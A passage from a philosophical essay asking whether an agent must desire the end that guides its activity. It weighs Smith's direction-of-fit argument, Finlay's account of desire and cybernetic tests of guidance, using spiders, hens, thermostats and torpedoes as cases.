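# Must an agent desire the end that guides its activity?

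## The claim to be judged and what a counterexample must show

Much of what people and other animals do is directed at an outcome. A swallow carries mud to a ledge to build a nest, a cat creeps toward a bird to catch it, and a man walks across town to get a haircut. This outcome is the activity's end, or goal. An activity has an end even if it fails to reach it, as when the bird flies off before the cat can catch it. It is natural to explain the man's end by a desire, since he went to the barber because he wanted a haircut. It is much less clear that the swallow's work calls for the same kind of explanation, and philosophers disagree about whether an activity can have an end that its agent does not want.

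The claim at issue, the desire requirement, is that an end guides an activity only if the activity's agent desires that end. The agent is whoever or whatever carries out the activity. Guidance is the adjustment of an activity, while it goes on, to keep it on course for its end. The claim covers the man, the cat and the swallow, because it is not limited to human beings or to deliberate action.

### Ends without foresight

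The doubt goes back at least to Aristotle, who remarked in the *Physics* that animals make things without art, inquiry or deliberation, and that people were already arguing over whether spiders and ants work by intelligence or by some other faculty. He thought that the swallow makes its nest and the spider its web by nature and yet for an end. He said the same of plants, which grow leaves to shade their fruit and send their roots down for nourishment. He answered the objection that no deliberation is visible in these cases by saying that art does not deliberate either, and that if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, the wood would produce ships by nature.

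The reply refutes the argument that an agent that does not deliberate has no end. It does not address the desire requirement, because an agent can want something without deliberating about it, as when a thirsty man reaches for a glass without thinking. A spider that wants its fly but never deliberates is consistent with both Aristotle's view and the requirement. Roots are the bolder example, since hardly anyone thinks a root wants anything, but using them requires accepting that growing is an activity and that the plant is its agent.

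Thomas Aquinas, in the thirteenth century, accepted that nature acts for ends and asked how things that know nothing of an end can tend toward it. In the *Summa Theologica*, under the question *Whether it is proper to the rational nature to act for an end*, he argues that every agent acts for an end, since an agent with no tendency to some definite effect would not do one thing rather than another. He holds that human beings move themselves toward their ends, while God directs all things that lack reason toward theirs, as an archer sends an arrow to its target. In his "Fifth Way", which Weigel (2024) quotes in *Notes on Finality in Aquinas's Fifth Way*, Aquinas uses this idea to argue for God's existence. He reasons that bodies without intelligence regularly reach what is best, so something with intelligence must direct them.

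Aquinas still links ends to minds, but the mind need not belong to the thing that moves toward the end. The desire requirement is stricter because the desire must be the agent's own. Aquinas's arrow is not a counterexample to it. The target is the end of the arrow's flight and the arrow has no desires, but nothing guides the arrow once it has left the string. If a gust pushes it off line, it stays off line. Aquinas does not treat animals quite like arrows, since he holds that they apprehend their ends, though not as ends. In *Whether intention is within the competency of irrational animals*, he denies them intention in the proper sense but allows that they move "through desiring the end by natural instinct". He therefore does not support the view that animals have ends without desires.

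William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), held that the nervous system directs an animal's instinctive acts to their ends. He adopted the usual definition of instinct as the faculty of acting so as to produce certain ends "without foresight of the ends" and without previous education. On his account, a cat chases a mouse because the sight of it sets off the chase, and the cat needs no notion of life, death or self-preservation. A broody hen sits on eggs with no inkling of chickens, because to her a nestful of eggs is simply the thing to sit on. Each step of an instinct seems to the animal worth taking for its own sake. James quotes G. H. Schneider on how a hamster stores corn. Schneider identifies separate impulses to pick the corn up, carry it home and lay it down there. He also says the hamster desires to strip the ear and hurry back to its hole, but he never mentions a desire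 to have food in store.

James sets a limit to this blindness. An insect that lays her eggs where she will never see them hatch does so blindly every time. But a hen that has already hatched a brood can hardly sit on her second nest without some expectation of the result, and James supposes that the idea of chickens would encourage her. Two hens may therefore sit in the same way even though only one has the end in view.

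James gives better support for the claim that instinctive action lacks foresight of its end than for the claim that the end guides it. He defines instinct as *producing* its end, and explains it as a reaction to a particular stimulus, as automatic as a sneeze. A sneeze clears the nose, but it isn't guided toward that end. Before the hen sitting on eggs for the first time can count against the desire requirement, someone has to show that her sitting is guided toward hatching and doesn't merely happen to result in it.

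### What a counterexample must show

Much of the requirement's present appeal comes from the theory of human action. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* recounts, Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that we explain an action by citing a desire, which expresses the end, and a belief about how the action will serve that end. He held that these two states also cause the action. Kieran Setiya later added that the desire must not only start the behaviour but keep guiding it toward the desire's object. The general doctrine is the Humean theory of motivation, which PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* describes as the view that motivation always requires desire.

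These views are about intentional action, and people who accept them need not accept the desire requirement, which covers more than intentional action. Davidson concluded that animals cannot act intentionally, so a spider without desires would not have been a counterexample to his theory. Pacherie (2026) says in *Agency* that philosophers who take human intentional action as their model find it hard to give a positive account of simpler agents. The desire requirement results from applying the human model to those agents unchanged.

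The requirement is universal, so a single agent whose activity has an end it does not want is enough to refute it. A defender may fall back on the claim that agents *usually* desire the ends that guide them, and that may well be true. But the original claim was attractive because it let us infer "this agent desires E" from "this activity is on course for E". Once there is one exception, that inference needs independent support in every new case.

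A counterexample must show that some end E guides the activity and that the agent does not desire E. If the only reason to say that the end of Larry's walk was a haircut is that he wanted one, we cannot then claim that he did not want one. The evidence that E guides the activity must therefore come from something other than a desire, such as how the activity responds to disturbance or the history that explains why creatures of this kind engage in it.

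Defenders of the requirement have a matching obligation not to make it true by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) quotes Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that the "primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". As a sign, trying is evidence of wanting, and other evidence can outweigh it. Someone who treats the remark as a definition rules out counterexamples by choice of words, without learning whether a spider, for example, wants anything.

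### Four cases

A spider walks toward a fly, its legs working together, and changes its path when something blocks the way. Harry Frankfurt made such a spider a standard example in the theory of action. It is an open question whether anything in the spider represents reaching the fly.

A well-fed kitten stalks a string, crouches and pounces. Its movements resemble those a cat uses to catch prey, though the string is not prey and the kitten may never have caught any.

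An infant totters from a chair to a table, falls, gets up and sets off again. This practice leads to skilled walking, which the infant has seen others do but has never done.

A chess player works for forty moves to checkmate her opponent. Afterwards she says she did not care whether she won and only wanted a good game.

Each of these looks at first like an activity whose end its agent does not desire. Whether it is one depends on some distinctions that the quick description does not make.

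### Whose end, and which one

An organ, an activity and an agent can each have an end, and these ends can differ. The kitten's claws are for seizing things. Its stalking may be for practice, according to an old and influential account of play that Karl Groos made famous and that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still lists among the candidates. The kitten itself seems to be after the string. Suppose someone argues that the desire requirement is false because the kitten's play has hunting skill as its end and the kitten has no desire for hunting skill. This argument works only if hunting skill *guides* the play. If the kitten changes direction when the string moves, and would change nothing if the play stopped improving its hunting, then capturing the string is the end that guides the pounce, and the kitten may want that very much. Hunting skill would still be the function of the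 play, but the kitten's lack of desire for it would not count against the desire requirement, which concerns only the ends that guide activities.

It is easy to make the same mistake about the infant, who is two steps from the table but months from walking skillfully. A case based on the end of walking skillfully shows nothing about the end of reaching the table.

### Thin and full desire

The word "desire" covers states of very different strength. The simplest theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that for an organism to desire p is for it to be disposed to act so as to bring about p. Any state that meets this condition is a thin desire. The standard objection is that the condition is too broad. A woman with a tendency to stutter is disposed to act so as to stutter, so the theory implies that she desires to stutter. Michael Smith's stricter version requires a disposition to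 take whatever actions the organism *believes* are likely to bring about p, so a creature without beliefs cannot have a desire of that kind.

A full desire is a state that represents an outcome and gives it a value, so that behaviour changes when the value changes. A representation is an inner state that stands for something, can be wrong about it, and helps produce behaviour. The woman who stutters may represent her stutter, but she sets no value on it, so she has no full desire for it.

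How easily the requirement can be refuted depends on which sense of "desire" it uses. In the thin sense, it is nearly irrefutable, because finding that a spider corrects its path so as to reach a fly is the same, or almost the same, as finding that it has a disposition to reach the fly. But "desire" then adds little to what we already mean by "guidance." In the full sense, the requirement is a substantive claim about what goes on inside spiders and infants, and it could turn out to be false. If one party to a dispute means the thin sense and the other means the full sense, they are not disagreeing about the spider.

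An agent can fully desire an end without being enthusiastic about pursuing it. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) distinguishes wanting something in a merely behavioural sense, which is being disposed to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it. He finds versions of this distinction in many earlier writers. One of his examples, from Justin Gosling, is a man who longs for a country walk but reluctantly goes to sit with a depressed acquaintance instead. The visit doesn't attract him, but he still has a full desire to help, because he represents the other man's recovery, it matters to him, and he would take his walk if it stopped mattering. Reluctant agents like him are common, but they are not counterexamples to the requirement.

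### The end and the activity

James's hen wants to sit and Schneider's hamster wants to hurry home. These are desires to *do* something, and an agent can have such a desire without desiring the outcome of the activity. The infant may simply like tottering about. Such a case counts against the desire requirement if the outcome guides the activity, because the requirement is that the agent desire the end. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that the agent must desire either the end or the activity. Setiya's formula, that an agent who does something intentionally wants to do that thing, is closer to this weaker claim than it first appears.

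Sometimes an activity has no end separate from itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action explains that Aristotle distinguished making, which succeeds when a product exists apart from it, from acting in a narrower sense, which succeeds in being done well. A person who wants to build a house for the pleasure of building may not care about the house, but an activity such as keeping a promise has no separate product to be indifferent to. Chess is hard to classify because checkmate is an outcome, yet trying to bring it about is a large part of playing chess.

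Despite her remark, the chess player may want the checkmate merely as a means, because a game in which she did not want it would be dull. This is still a desire, and the requirement is not that agents want their ends for their own sake. Her indifference the next morning is weak evidence too, since the requirement concerns what she wanted while playing.

### No desire and no representation

An agent can lack a full desire for E because it does not represent E, or because it represents E but does not value it. If the spider is a counterexample, it is one because it lacks the representation. The chess player knows what checkmate is, so she can be a counterexample only if she does not value it. The two kinds of counterexample require different evidence, and both are hard to establish. Failing to find a representation in a spider does not show that it has none, and James's two hens are a reason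 not to infer the presence or absence of a representation from outward behaviour. An agent that does not represent E may still have a thin desire for it, because a disposition to bring something about need not involve representing it.

### The order of judgement

The questions below are ordered so that a proposed counterexample that fails an early one need not be tested against the later ones.

1. What is the activity, and is its agent the whole creature or only some part of it?
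2. Which outcome, exactly, is the proposed end E?
3. Does the activity adjust so as to stay on course for E, or does it merely tend to result in E?
4. Can one show this without relying on what the agent wants?
5. Is the desire in question thin or full?
6. Does the agent represent E at all?
7. If it does, did E have any value for the agent at the time, even as a means?
8. If the agent wanted only to do the activity, is E really something separate from doing it well?
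9. Does the case refute the requirement for all activities, or also the narrower one for intentional action?

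## Deciding what counts as a desire

The best argument for the desire requirement comes from the theory of human motivation. It starts from the premise that nobody can be motivated without a goal, and concludes that to have a goal is already to desire something. If this holds for every creature that has a goal, then every creature desires the end that guides its activity, and the requirement has no counterexamples.

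### Smith's argument from direction of fit

Smith gave the standard version in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) and restated its core in *Reason and Desire* (1988). This version has three steps.

1. To be motivated to do something is to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state with a content that the world has to fit.
3. To be in a state of that kind is to desire.

It follows that anyone who is motivated to do something has a desire.

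The idea of fit goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe, who imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list has butter on it and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in the record. A desire is like the shopping list and a belief is like the detective's record, and philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit.

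Smith later described the difference as one between two dispositions, in a formula that Law (2007) examines in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*. A belief that p tends to disappear when the believer perceives that p is false, whereas a desire that p tends to persist and disposes the person to bring p about. A woman who believes that the kettle is full stops believing it when she looks inside and finds it empty. If she wants it full, she goes to the tap to fill it. Smith concludes that a belief is the wrong kind of state to give anyone a goal, because a mismatch between a belief and the world is a reason to change the belief rather than the world.

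The link between motivation and goals is hard to dispute when a person acts for a reason, and Smith treats it as part of the concept of a motive. But the desire requirement is about guidance, so to reach it from Smith's conclusion we have to add that an agent is motivated to pursue any end that guides its activity. We can safely assume this about a man on his way to the barber, but assuming it about the spider comes very close to assuming the point in dispute, because someone who thinks that the spider wants nothing will also deny that it has motives.

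The claim that having a goal consists in being in a certain state is more contentious than it looks. Boyle and Lavin (2010), in *Goodness and Desire*, observe that almost all philosophers now explain the goal of an action by a psychological state that precedes and causes the movement. They defend an older, Aristotelian view, on which explanation by ends applies to anything that moves or changes itself, including a plant that feeds and grows. The kind of thing the plant is gives its growth an end and sets the standard for its doing well. On this view, an oak could have an end without being in any state that the world has to fit. Boyle and Lavin don't claim that their case is conclusive, but Smith's argument extends to all living agents only if the view is false, and the three steps contain no argument against it.

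The last step requires that states of this kind always be desires. In *Reason and Desire*, Smith says only that this "seems plausible" and refers the reader to the earlier paper for the argument. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply in the same journal, denies that Smith's arguments would settle the issue in his favor.

Law argues against the account of fit with examples. A person standing somewhere high may go on believing that she is about to fall, even though she perceives how solid her support is. A teacher who has measured the two lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion goes on believing that they are equal, even though they look unequal. Some desires, meanwhile, fade when the person sees that they will not be satisfied. Law cites Amartya Sen's finding that Indian women rated their health higher than men did, although they were no healthier. Sen attributed their contentment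 to knowing they had less access to health care, and Law infers that they had stopped wanting the care they did not expect to get. Judging an animal's desires by how long it persists can therefore mislead, because an animal that abandons a search may have wanted the thing until the search became hopeless.

Law also argues that a single state can have both directions of fit. Suppose someone offers a man a fortune for believing that pixies are marching along the wall, and he succeeds. The evidence gives him a reason to drop the belief and the money gives him a reason to keep it, so Law concludes that the belief ought to go by one standard and stay by another. But an opponent of Smith needs more than this, because a reason to keep the belief is not a tendency to put pixies on the wall, and having a goal can't consist in a state without any such tendency.

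So Smith can probably keep the claim that ordinary beliefs are not goals, but it is harder for him to derive a positive account of desire from direction of fit. Lauria (2017), in *The 'Guise of the Ought-to-Be'*, starts from the same intuition, that the world should conform to our desires, and uses it to criticise the view that a desire is a disposition to act. Lauria holds instead that to desire something is to represent it as what ought to be. On this view, a spider that desires to reach flies must represent reaching them as what ought to be, which is very different from being disposed to reach them.

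### Trying to get, pro attitudes and talk of goals

Anscombe's remark that trying to get is the primitive sign of wanting also supports the requirement. It suggests that we can observe wanting rather than merely guess at it, since we can see that the cat wants the bird by watching what it does. But in *Intention* (1957), where the remark occurs, Anscombe limits trying to get to creatures with sensation. Stretching out toward a thing counts only if the creature in some sense knows that the thing is there. A root that grows toward water is therefore not trying to get it, though a spider that sees its fly may be. Someone who relies on Anscombe to connect guidance with wanting has to show in each case that the agent perceives what it is after.

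Donald Davidson widened the class of states that can play desire's role in explaining action. He used the term "pro attitude" for any favourable attitude toward actions of a certain kind, including moral views, aesthetic principles and social conventions as well as wants and urges. In his formula, which Finlay quotes in *Motivation to the Means*, a person's primary reason for an action consists of a pro attitude toward actions with a certain property and a belief that this action has that property. For example, a man flips a switch because he favours turning on the light and believes that flipping the switch is a way to do it.

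The term "pro attitude" is broad enough to cover some apparent counterexamples. A man who visits a sick colleague out of duty, with no wish to go, still has a pro attitude toward doing his duty. But because principles and conventions also count as pro attitudes, we learn little about an agent's mind from the claim that every intentional action involves one.

Andrew Woodfield's *Teleology* (1976) offered a general theory of goals. According to Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), Woodfield thought that our core concept of a goal involves wanting to achieve it, and that we also have a broader concept, which covers any process that results from an inner state suitably analogous to wanting. On this view, when we say that a spider or a guided missile has a goal, we are extending to it a way of talking that fits us best.

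The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel replied in 1977 with the example of a tadpole, whose development into a frog he regarded as a genuinely goal-directed process. On Woodfield's account, something inside the tadpole would have to represent the goal and resemble a desire for it. The best candidate is some complex arrangement of genetic material, and Nagel saw no useful sense in which that resembles a desire or a belief. Okasha finds Nagel's objection strong, because the growth of a body is not much like the deliberate pursuit of a goal. He adds that Woodfield may still be right that attributing goals to organisms is somewhat anthropomorphic.

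The tadpole example is a stronger objection to Woodfield's theory than to the desire requirement. Turning into a frog happens in a tadpole, and few people would call it something the tadpole *does*, like swimming. Okasha points out that when a behaviour has a goal, we can usually ascribe that goal to the animal as well. If the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach a warmer place, then that is also the swallow's goal. We can't do the same with internal processes. A defender of the requirement can therefore grant that the tadpole's development has an end but deny that the tadpole is the agent of that development.

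Woodfield's broader concept does not help the defender, because a state that is merely analogous to wanting is not wanting. If the spider has only such a state, it has an end that it does not desire. A defender could reply that a close enough analogue *is* a desire, but would then have to say how close it must be.

### The thermostat

When a room drops to seventeen degrees, a thermostat set to twenty turns on the heating until the room is back at twenty. The thermometer reading changes to match the room, but the setting stays the same while the heating brings the room back to it. If a desire is any state that persists through a mismatch with the world and disposes its owner to remove the mismatch, the thermostat desires a warm room.

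Some philosophers are willing to accept that thermostats have desires, and no fact about thermostats will prove them wrong. But they are using "desire" in the thin sense, which makes it true by definition that an agent desires the end that guides its activity, so we learn nothing new about the spider.

If "desire" instead means full desire, it requires both representing an outcome and placing a value on it. Smith's account of goals may supply the representation, if we take his talk of a state's content literally, but it doesn't supply the value. A bird might have an inner picture of a finished nest, work until the nest matches the picture, and go on building in the same way however badly nests had served it. This bird would have a goal in Smith's sense, because the world has to fit its picture. But it would have no full desire for a nest, because changes in the value of nests wouldn't affect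 what it does. Such birds may not exist, but we can describe one without contradiction, so the step from having a goal to having a full desire needs support besides direction of fit, which Smith's three steps don't provide.

*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* makes a similar complaint about the broader Humean tradition. It argues that Humeans vacillate between the ordinary notion of desire, as an event in the world with causal power, and versions modified to serve the needs of a theoretical first principle. A defender of the requirement does much the same thing if they use full desire to make it interesting and thin desire to protect it from counterexamples.

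The defender's best reply is that "desire" has an intermediate sense, which excludes the thermostat but requires less than full desire does. A thirsty woman can respond to thirst in many ways, and her response depends on whether she thinks the nearest drink is in the tap, the fridge or the shop. Smith's own definition of desire captures this dependence by tying the disposition to beliefs about means. A thermostat has only one response to cold and no beliefs about how to warm a room, so it doesn't meet the definition.

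The defender can add that desires in this sense do explain actions. Finlay concedes that it is trivial to explain a person's action by saying that she had a desire. But saying which desire she had is informative, because the same action can come from many different desires. A woman who walks to the window may want some air, or she may want to see who is shouting.

This is a good answer to the charge that desires explain nothing, but a less good defence of the requirement. We learn which end the woman at the window is pursuing, but someone who has shown that E guides an activity already knows this. The new information is that the agent's pursuit of E depends on its beliefs about the means. This is nearly always true of adult humans, but we would have to find out whether it is true of a spider that walks around an obstacle. If it is not, the defender would have to accept the spider as a counterexample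 or show, on grounds other than the missing desire, that reaching the fly does not guide its walk.

Another way to give the requirement content is to add a mark of desire independent of behaviour. Sinhababu (2005), in *What desire is*, proposes that a person who desires B does whatever she occurrently believes can bring B about, and that her feelings also respond to B's prospects. She may, for instance, feel some pleasure when B starts to seem more likely, or some displeasure when it starts to seem less likely. The condition about action is too strong, since a person with two conflicting desires can't act on both. The condition about feeling makes the requirement substantive but also much easier to refute, because one agent that pursues an end without these feelings would be enough.

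A defender might answer that the requirement is a claim about concepts, so we should not expect to test it against cases at all. Boyle and Lavin say something like this about the guise of the good, the thesis that we desire things only as being in some way good. Anyone who describes a counterexample has to use the words "desire" and "good", and the thesis is about the proper use of those words. Boyle and Lavin recommend judging the thesis by the role its concepts play in a sound theory of action. The advice is reasonable, and a defender who applies it to the desire requirement has to explain how it helps a theory of action to use "desire" so broadly that every guided activity involves one. If it helps by letting us infer other things about the agent, such as that it would be disappointed to fail, those things need evidence of their own.

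### Desires that explain and desires that follow from the action

Nobody doubts that humans have desires. We can still doubt whether a particular desire explains what someone did, since we are quick to infer that a person who did something on purpose must have wanted to do it. Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that this inference can be sound even when the desire plays no part in explaining the action.

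Hunger simply comes over us, but we form the desire to go shopping in light of something else, such as an empty fridge. Nagel calls desires of the second kind motivated, and describes them as "arrived at by decision and after deliberation". He grants that a desire underlies every intentional action. But suppose a man saves money because he will need it in thirty years. The thought of his future needs may move him to save. We can correctly say that he wants to be provided for in old age, since he is acting for that end. It does not follow that he already had this desire and that it gave the thought its power to move him.

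Nagel does not make clear what a motivated desire is. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* points to one passage where he denies that such desires need play any part in causing the action, and to another soon after about desires that the agent necessarily experiences in acting and that are "motivated exactly as the action is". The difference matters for the man who saves for his old age. If the thought of old age produces both the saving and a real state of wanting, he desires his end and meets the requirement, even though the desire is a by-product. If "he wants to be provided for" means only that he is saving for that purpose, we have found no desire in him, and he meets the requirement in name only.

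G. F. Schueler drew a related distinction in *Desire* (1995). In one sense of "want", a person wants to do whatever she does intentionally. In another, she wants to do something only if she has what Schueler calls a proper desire to do it. She can act without a proper desire, and Schueler remarks, in a passage that Finlay quotes, that doing so can seem perfectly sensible. A father who goes to a dull school meeting because he thinks he ought to may have no proper desire to be there. He can then truthfully say that he doesn't want to go. If we reply that he must have wanted to, since he went, we are using "want" in the first sense.

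Smith replies to Thomas Nagel that beliefs can explain desires but can't motivate them. Someone who believes that the museum closes on Tuesdays and that today is Tuesday may conclude that it is closed today. The first two beliefs explain the third, but it would be odd to call them her motives for holding it. Smith argues that a belief might likewise lead a rational person to form a desire without being a motive for the desire, and that the desire would still be what motivates her to act. This seems right about the word "motive", but it doesn't answer Nagel's worry that the belief alone may account for the action. Smith's reason for thinking the desire indispensable is that only a desire can embody a goal, and this is again the last step of the argument under examination.

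A desire that we ascribe merely because the agent acted can't be evidence for the requirement, since we would have ascribed it whatever the agent was like. We need some sign of the desire besides the action. If the father had a proper desire to attend, he would be sorry to hear that the school had cancelled the meeting. In animals, experimenters can look for such a sign through outcome devaluation, in which they make a reward unattractive and check whether the animal still works for it.

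A trace may also lead us to a different desire from the one we were looking for. Suppose the father is relieved when the school cancels the meeting. He had no proper desire to sit through it, but he may still care a great deal about his daughter's education and have meant to go for her sake. If so, he desires the end but not the means, and the desire requirement applies only to the end.

### Desiring as an activity

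Finlay thinks there is only one kind of desire, and that cases like the father's do not require a second. He considers the broader use of the word imprecise. On his view, we can intentionally do things we do not desire to do, because a desire for an end can move us to take the means without a separate desire for the means.

Finlay reaches this view through Thomas Nagel's puzzle about thirst. Thirst makes a person want to drink, but it is less obvious how it can make her put a coin in a drinks machine. Nagel and others concluded that reason has to transfer the motivation from the end to the means. Finlay argues that if desiring an end involves motivation at all, it must be motivation toward making the end come about, because many ends are not actions that a person could do. A mother who wants her children to be happy, for example, wants a state of affairs, which her children may bring about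 without her. A means, as Finlay uses the word, is a part of making the end come about, or a condition that helps to bring it about. A person who is motivated toward the end is therefore already motivated toward whatever she takes to be the means, so reason does not have to transfer the motivation.

This leaves the question of what motivation is when it produces no action. Finlay gives the example of Jason, who desires his brother's wife, Libby, but hides it all his life. He never flirts with her or gives her a suggestive look, and nobody else could find out how he feels. Finlay thinks that something must still be going on in Jason when he desires her, and identifies it as mental activity that serves the end. This activity can go as far as forming an intention or working out a plan, but it can also be very slight. While considering a job abroad, Jason may briefly count the separation from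 Libby as a reason to refuse, then immediately recoil from the thought. Even this brief weighing tends to protect his chances with her. The search for means is a more primitive form of such activity, and may run briefly and automatically even in someone who knows that there are none. A person with no such mental activity may be disposed to desire the end, but he does not desire it at that moment.

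This reverses the usual order of explanation. We ordinarily say that an activity has an end because somebody desires that end, whereas Finlay explains desiring in terms of a mental activity that has an end. We can then ask what gives that activity its end. It can't be another desire, because that would be another mental activity with an end, and the same question would arise endlessly.

Finlay anticipates a version of this problem. He replies that desiring is directed at an end, but no motive has to cause it. Neuroscience and psychology can explain what triggers it, and its earlier stages then help to cause the later ones, as when finding a means leads someone to intend it. This seems coherent, but it means that Jason's weighing of the job has an end that didn't have to come from a prior desire. We therefore have to understand what it is for an activity to have an end before we can understand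 Finlay's account of desiring. And if a mental activity can get its end from something other than a prior desire, we need a reason to think that a spider's walking can't.

*The Unity of Motive* (Güver 2024) raises the same question about outward behaviour. It defines desires as psychological dispositions that manifest themselves in goal-directed behaviour aimed at satisfying the object of the desire. If behaviour counts as goal-directed only when a desire lies behind it, the definition is circular. If something else makes behaviour goal-directed, we have to ask whether a creature without desires could have it too.

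In Finlay's sense of the word, anyone whose mental activity aims at E desires E, so a counterexample would have to be an outward activity that stays on course for E with no such mental activity behind it. Finlay thinks it highly plausible that every *action* arises from mental activity of this kind, though he does not defend the claim in *Motivation to the Means*. He regards a direct reaction to sensation as a reflex, not as something motivated by desire, and he holds that desire always operates together with belief, or at least know-how. On this view, a spider that reacted directly to the sight of the fly would not desire it, and the spider would be a counterexample if reaching the fly still guided its walk.

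Finlay's analysis is least convincing when it concerns things we can't control. A fan can want the Chicago Cubs to win the World Series without any thought of helping them. Finlay says that even here the mind looks for means in a rudimentary way, since some process of thought has to bring up the knowledge that there are none. This may be true, but such faint activity would be very hard to detect or rule out. Someone who adopts Finlay's sense of "desire" could always protect the requirement by supposing that the spider's mind was active for a moment before it moved.

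### What to ask in each sense

A judge should settle on one sense of "desire" before looking at the evidence, because the same agent can desire an end E in one sense and not in another. For each sense, the table gives the question to ask and the kind of agent that would be a counterexample to the requirement if E guides its activity.

| If "desire" means | Ask whether | A counterexample would be |
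|---|---|---|
| Thin desire | the agent has a disposition to bring E about | none, since guidance toward E already implies the disposition |
| Smith's disposition that works through belief | the agent changes its means when its beliefs about them change | an agent that stays on course for E without any beliefs about means |
| Sinhababu's combination of motivation and feeling | the agent's feelings respond to the prospects of E | an agent that pursues E without such feelings |
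| Finlay's mental activity | thought of some kind serves E before or during the activity | an agent that stays on course for E by reacting directly to sensation |
| Full desire | the agent represents E, and changes its behaviour when the value of E changes | an agent that stays on course for E but lacks the representation or sets no value on E |

Full desire is the most useful of these senses for the disputed cases. It is demanding enough that a spider or an infant might lack it, and it predicts a change in behaviour that observers can look for in creatures that can't report what they feel or think. Because it is so strict, however, a creature may lack a full desire for E and still have something that Smith or Finlay would call a desire. A judge who finds a counterexample in this sense should therefore say that it refutes only the requirement for full desire, and check the other senses separately.

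In every sense of "desire" except the thin one, the answer also depends on whether E really guides the activity. Smith's argument doesn't help establish this, because it starts with an agent that already has a goal.

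## Testing whether an activity is guided toward an end

We can test whether an end guides an activity, without appealing to what the agent wants, by interfering with the activity and seeing whether it still tends toward the same outcome. If a spider walking toward a fly goes around a twig that falls in its path, and turns when the fly moves, we have evidence that reaching the fly is the end of its walk. This evidence comes only from how the spider walks, so it leaves open whether the spider wants anything.

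### Correcting an error

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow 1943) built a general account of purpose around this idea and applied it to machines as well as animals. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as narrowing the gap between the present state and a goal.

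Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a goal. They define a goal as a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A torpedo that seeks out a ship behaves purposefully in this sense. Although a clock is designed for a purpose, its behaviour isn't purposeful because its orderly movement doesn't work toward any final condition.

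They admit that this definition is vague, and they use negative feedback to make it more precise. An object behaves under negative feedback when its margin of error, relative to the goal, controls what it does next. If the torpedo drifts to the left of the ship, signals from the ship make it turn right until it is back on course. The torpedo responds to signals it has already received, so the later collision does not cause its earlier movements.

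An activity can be corrected in response to error and still fail. When a patient with cerebellar disease carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings back and forth, more widely as the glass gets closer, until the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare him to a machine that overshoots a moving target, turns back too sharply and overshoots by more on the other side. His hand is responding to its error, but badly. The test should therefore be whether the corrections depend on the error, not simply whether the activity succeeds.

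An activity can also succeed without any correction. A frog strikes at a fly too quickly for signals about the fly's movements to get from its eyes to its muscles in time to change the strike. If the fly moves after the strike has begun, the frog misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues still count the strike as purposeful, apparently because signals from the fly set its direction beforehand. But guidance here means adjusting an activity while it goes on, so the fly does not guide the strike, although it may well guide the frog's turning to face it. Whether the activity is guided therefore depends on whether we are judging the strike or the whole hunt.

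We also need to be careful about what counts as being on course. A cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse is about to be, not where it is now. Someone who checked only whether the cat was heading straight for the mouse would conclude that it kept going astray.

### Stopping, persisting and trying something else

Russell (2018), in *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, gives a longer list of signs. The text is a chapter from a book of 1945 by the Scottish marine biologist E. S. Russell, who offered five rules that he thought normally, though not invariably, hold:

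1. Action stops when it reaches the goal.
2. If it doesn't reach the goal, it usually continues.
3. If one method fails, others may replace it, and if one of several methods is weak, the others may make up for it.
4. The same goal can be reached in different ways and from different beginnings.
5. Conditions limit the activity but do not determine it.

The rule about stopping is especially useful because an experimenter can supply the goal from outside and see whether the activity stops. A rabbit that has lost a lot of blood makes new red cells until their number is back to normal, and a mammal with too many red cells destroys the surplus. If an experimenter bleeds a rabbit and then quickly replaces the blood by transfusion, the rabbit neither makes extra cells nor destroys any. If the end were to replace the rabbit's own lost cells, it would still make new ones, and if the end were to get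 rid of cells from outside, it would destroy the transfused ones. Of these three possible ends, only a normal number of cells fits the result.

Another of Russell's examples is less clear than he suggests. A beetle on its back struggles until it is upright, but it also stops if someone gives it something to cling to. Russell takes this as a case in which the experimenter supplies the goal. But if the beetle stops when it grips a stick, while still on its back, the end of its struggle may have been to grip something, and getting upright may just be how it usually does that.

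Animals can be very persistent. A northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, commonly lays five to nine eggs. When someone in Massachusetts took an egg from one flicker's nest each day and left one behind, the bird laid seventy-one eggs in seventy-three days. Persistence without variation is weaker evidence that an activity is guided toward an end. A pair of sparrows built a nest in Russell's roof gutter and, though it was cleared away several times, rebuilt it in the same place each time. They might have done the same if the sight of an empty gutter simply triggered building.

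Variation is harder to explain in that way. A dung beetle that loses its hind legs pushes its ball with its middle legs and the stumps. If it loses its middle legs too, it pushes with the stumps and the end of its abdomen. It is helpless only when it loses its front legs. *Stentor*, a single-celled organism that lives in a tube, may respond to a stream of irritating particles by bending away, driving the water current back, or shrinking into its tube. If the irritation continues, it breaks loose and swims off. Since a single cell can pass the test, passing shouldn't be treated as proof of desire in anything but the thin sense.

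Russell believed that all living activity contains an element of striving, usually unconscious and without foresight of the end, and that no inorganic system strives. His rules don't establish this, because a homing torpedo satisfies many of them. It can approach a ship from many directions, keep turning until it hits, and compensate for currents. Either the torpedo also strives, or satisfying those rules is not enough to show striving.

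### The water in the blood

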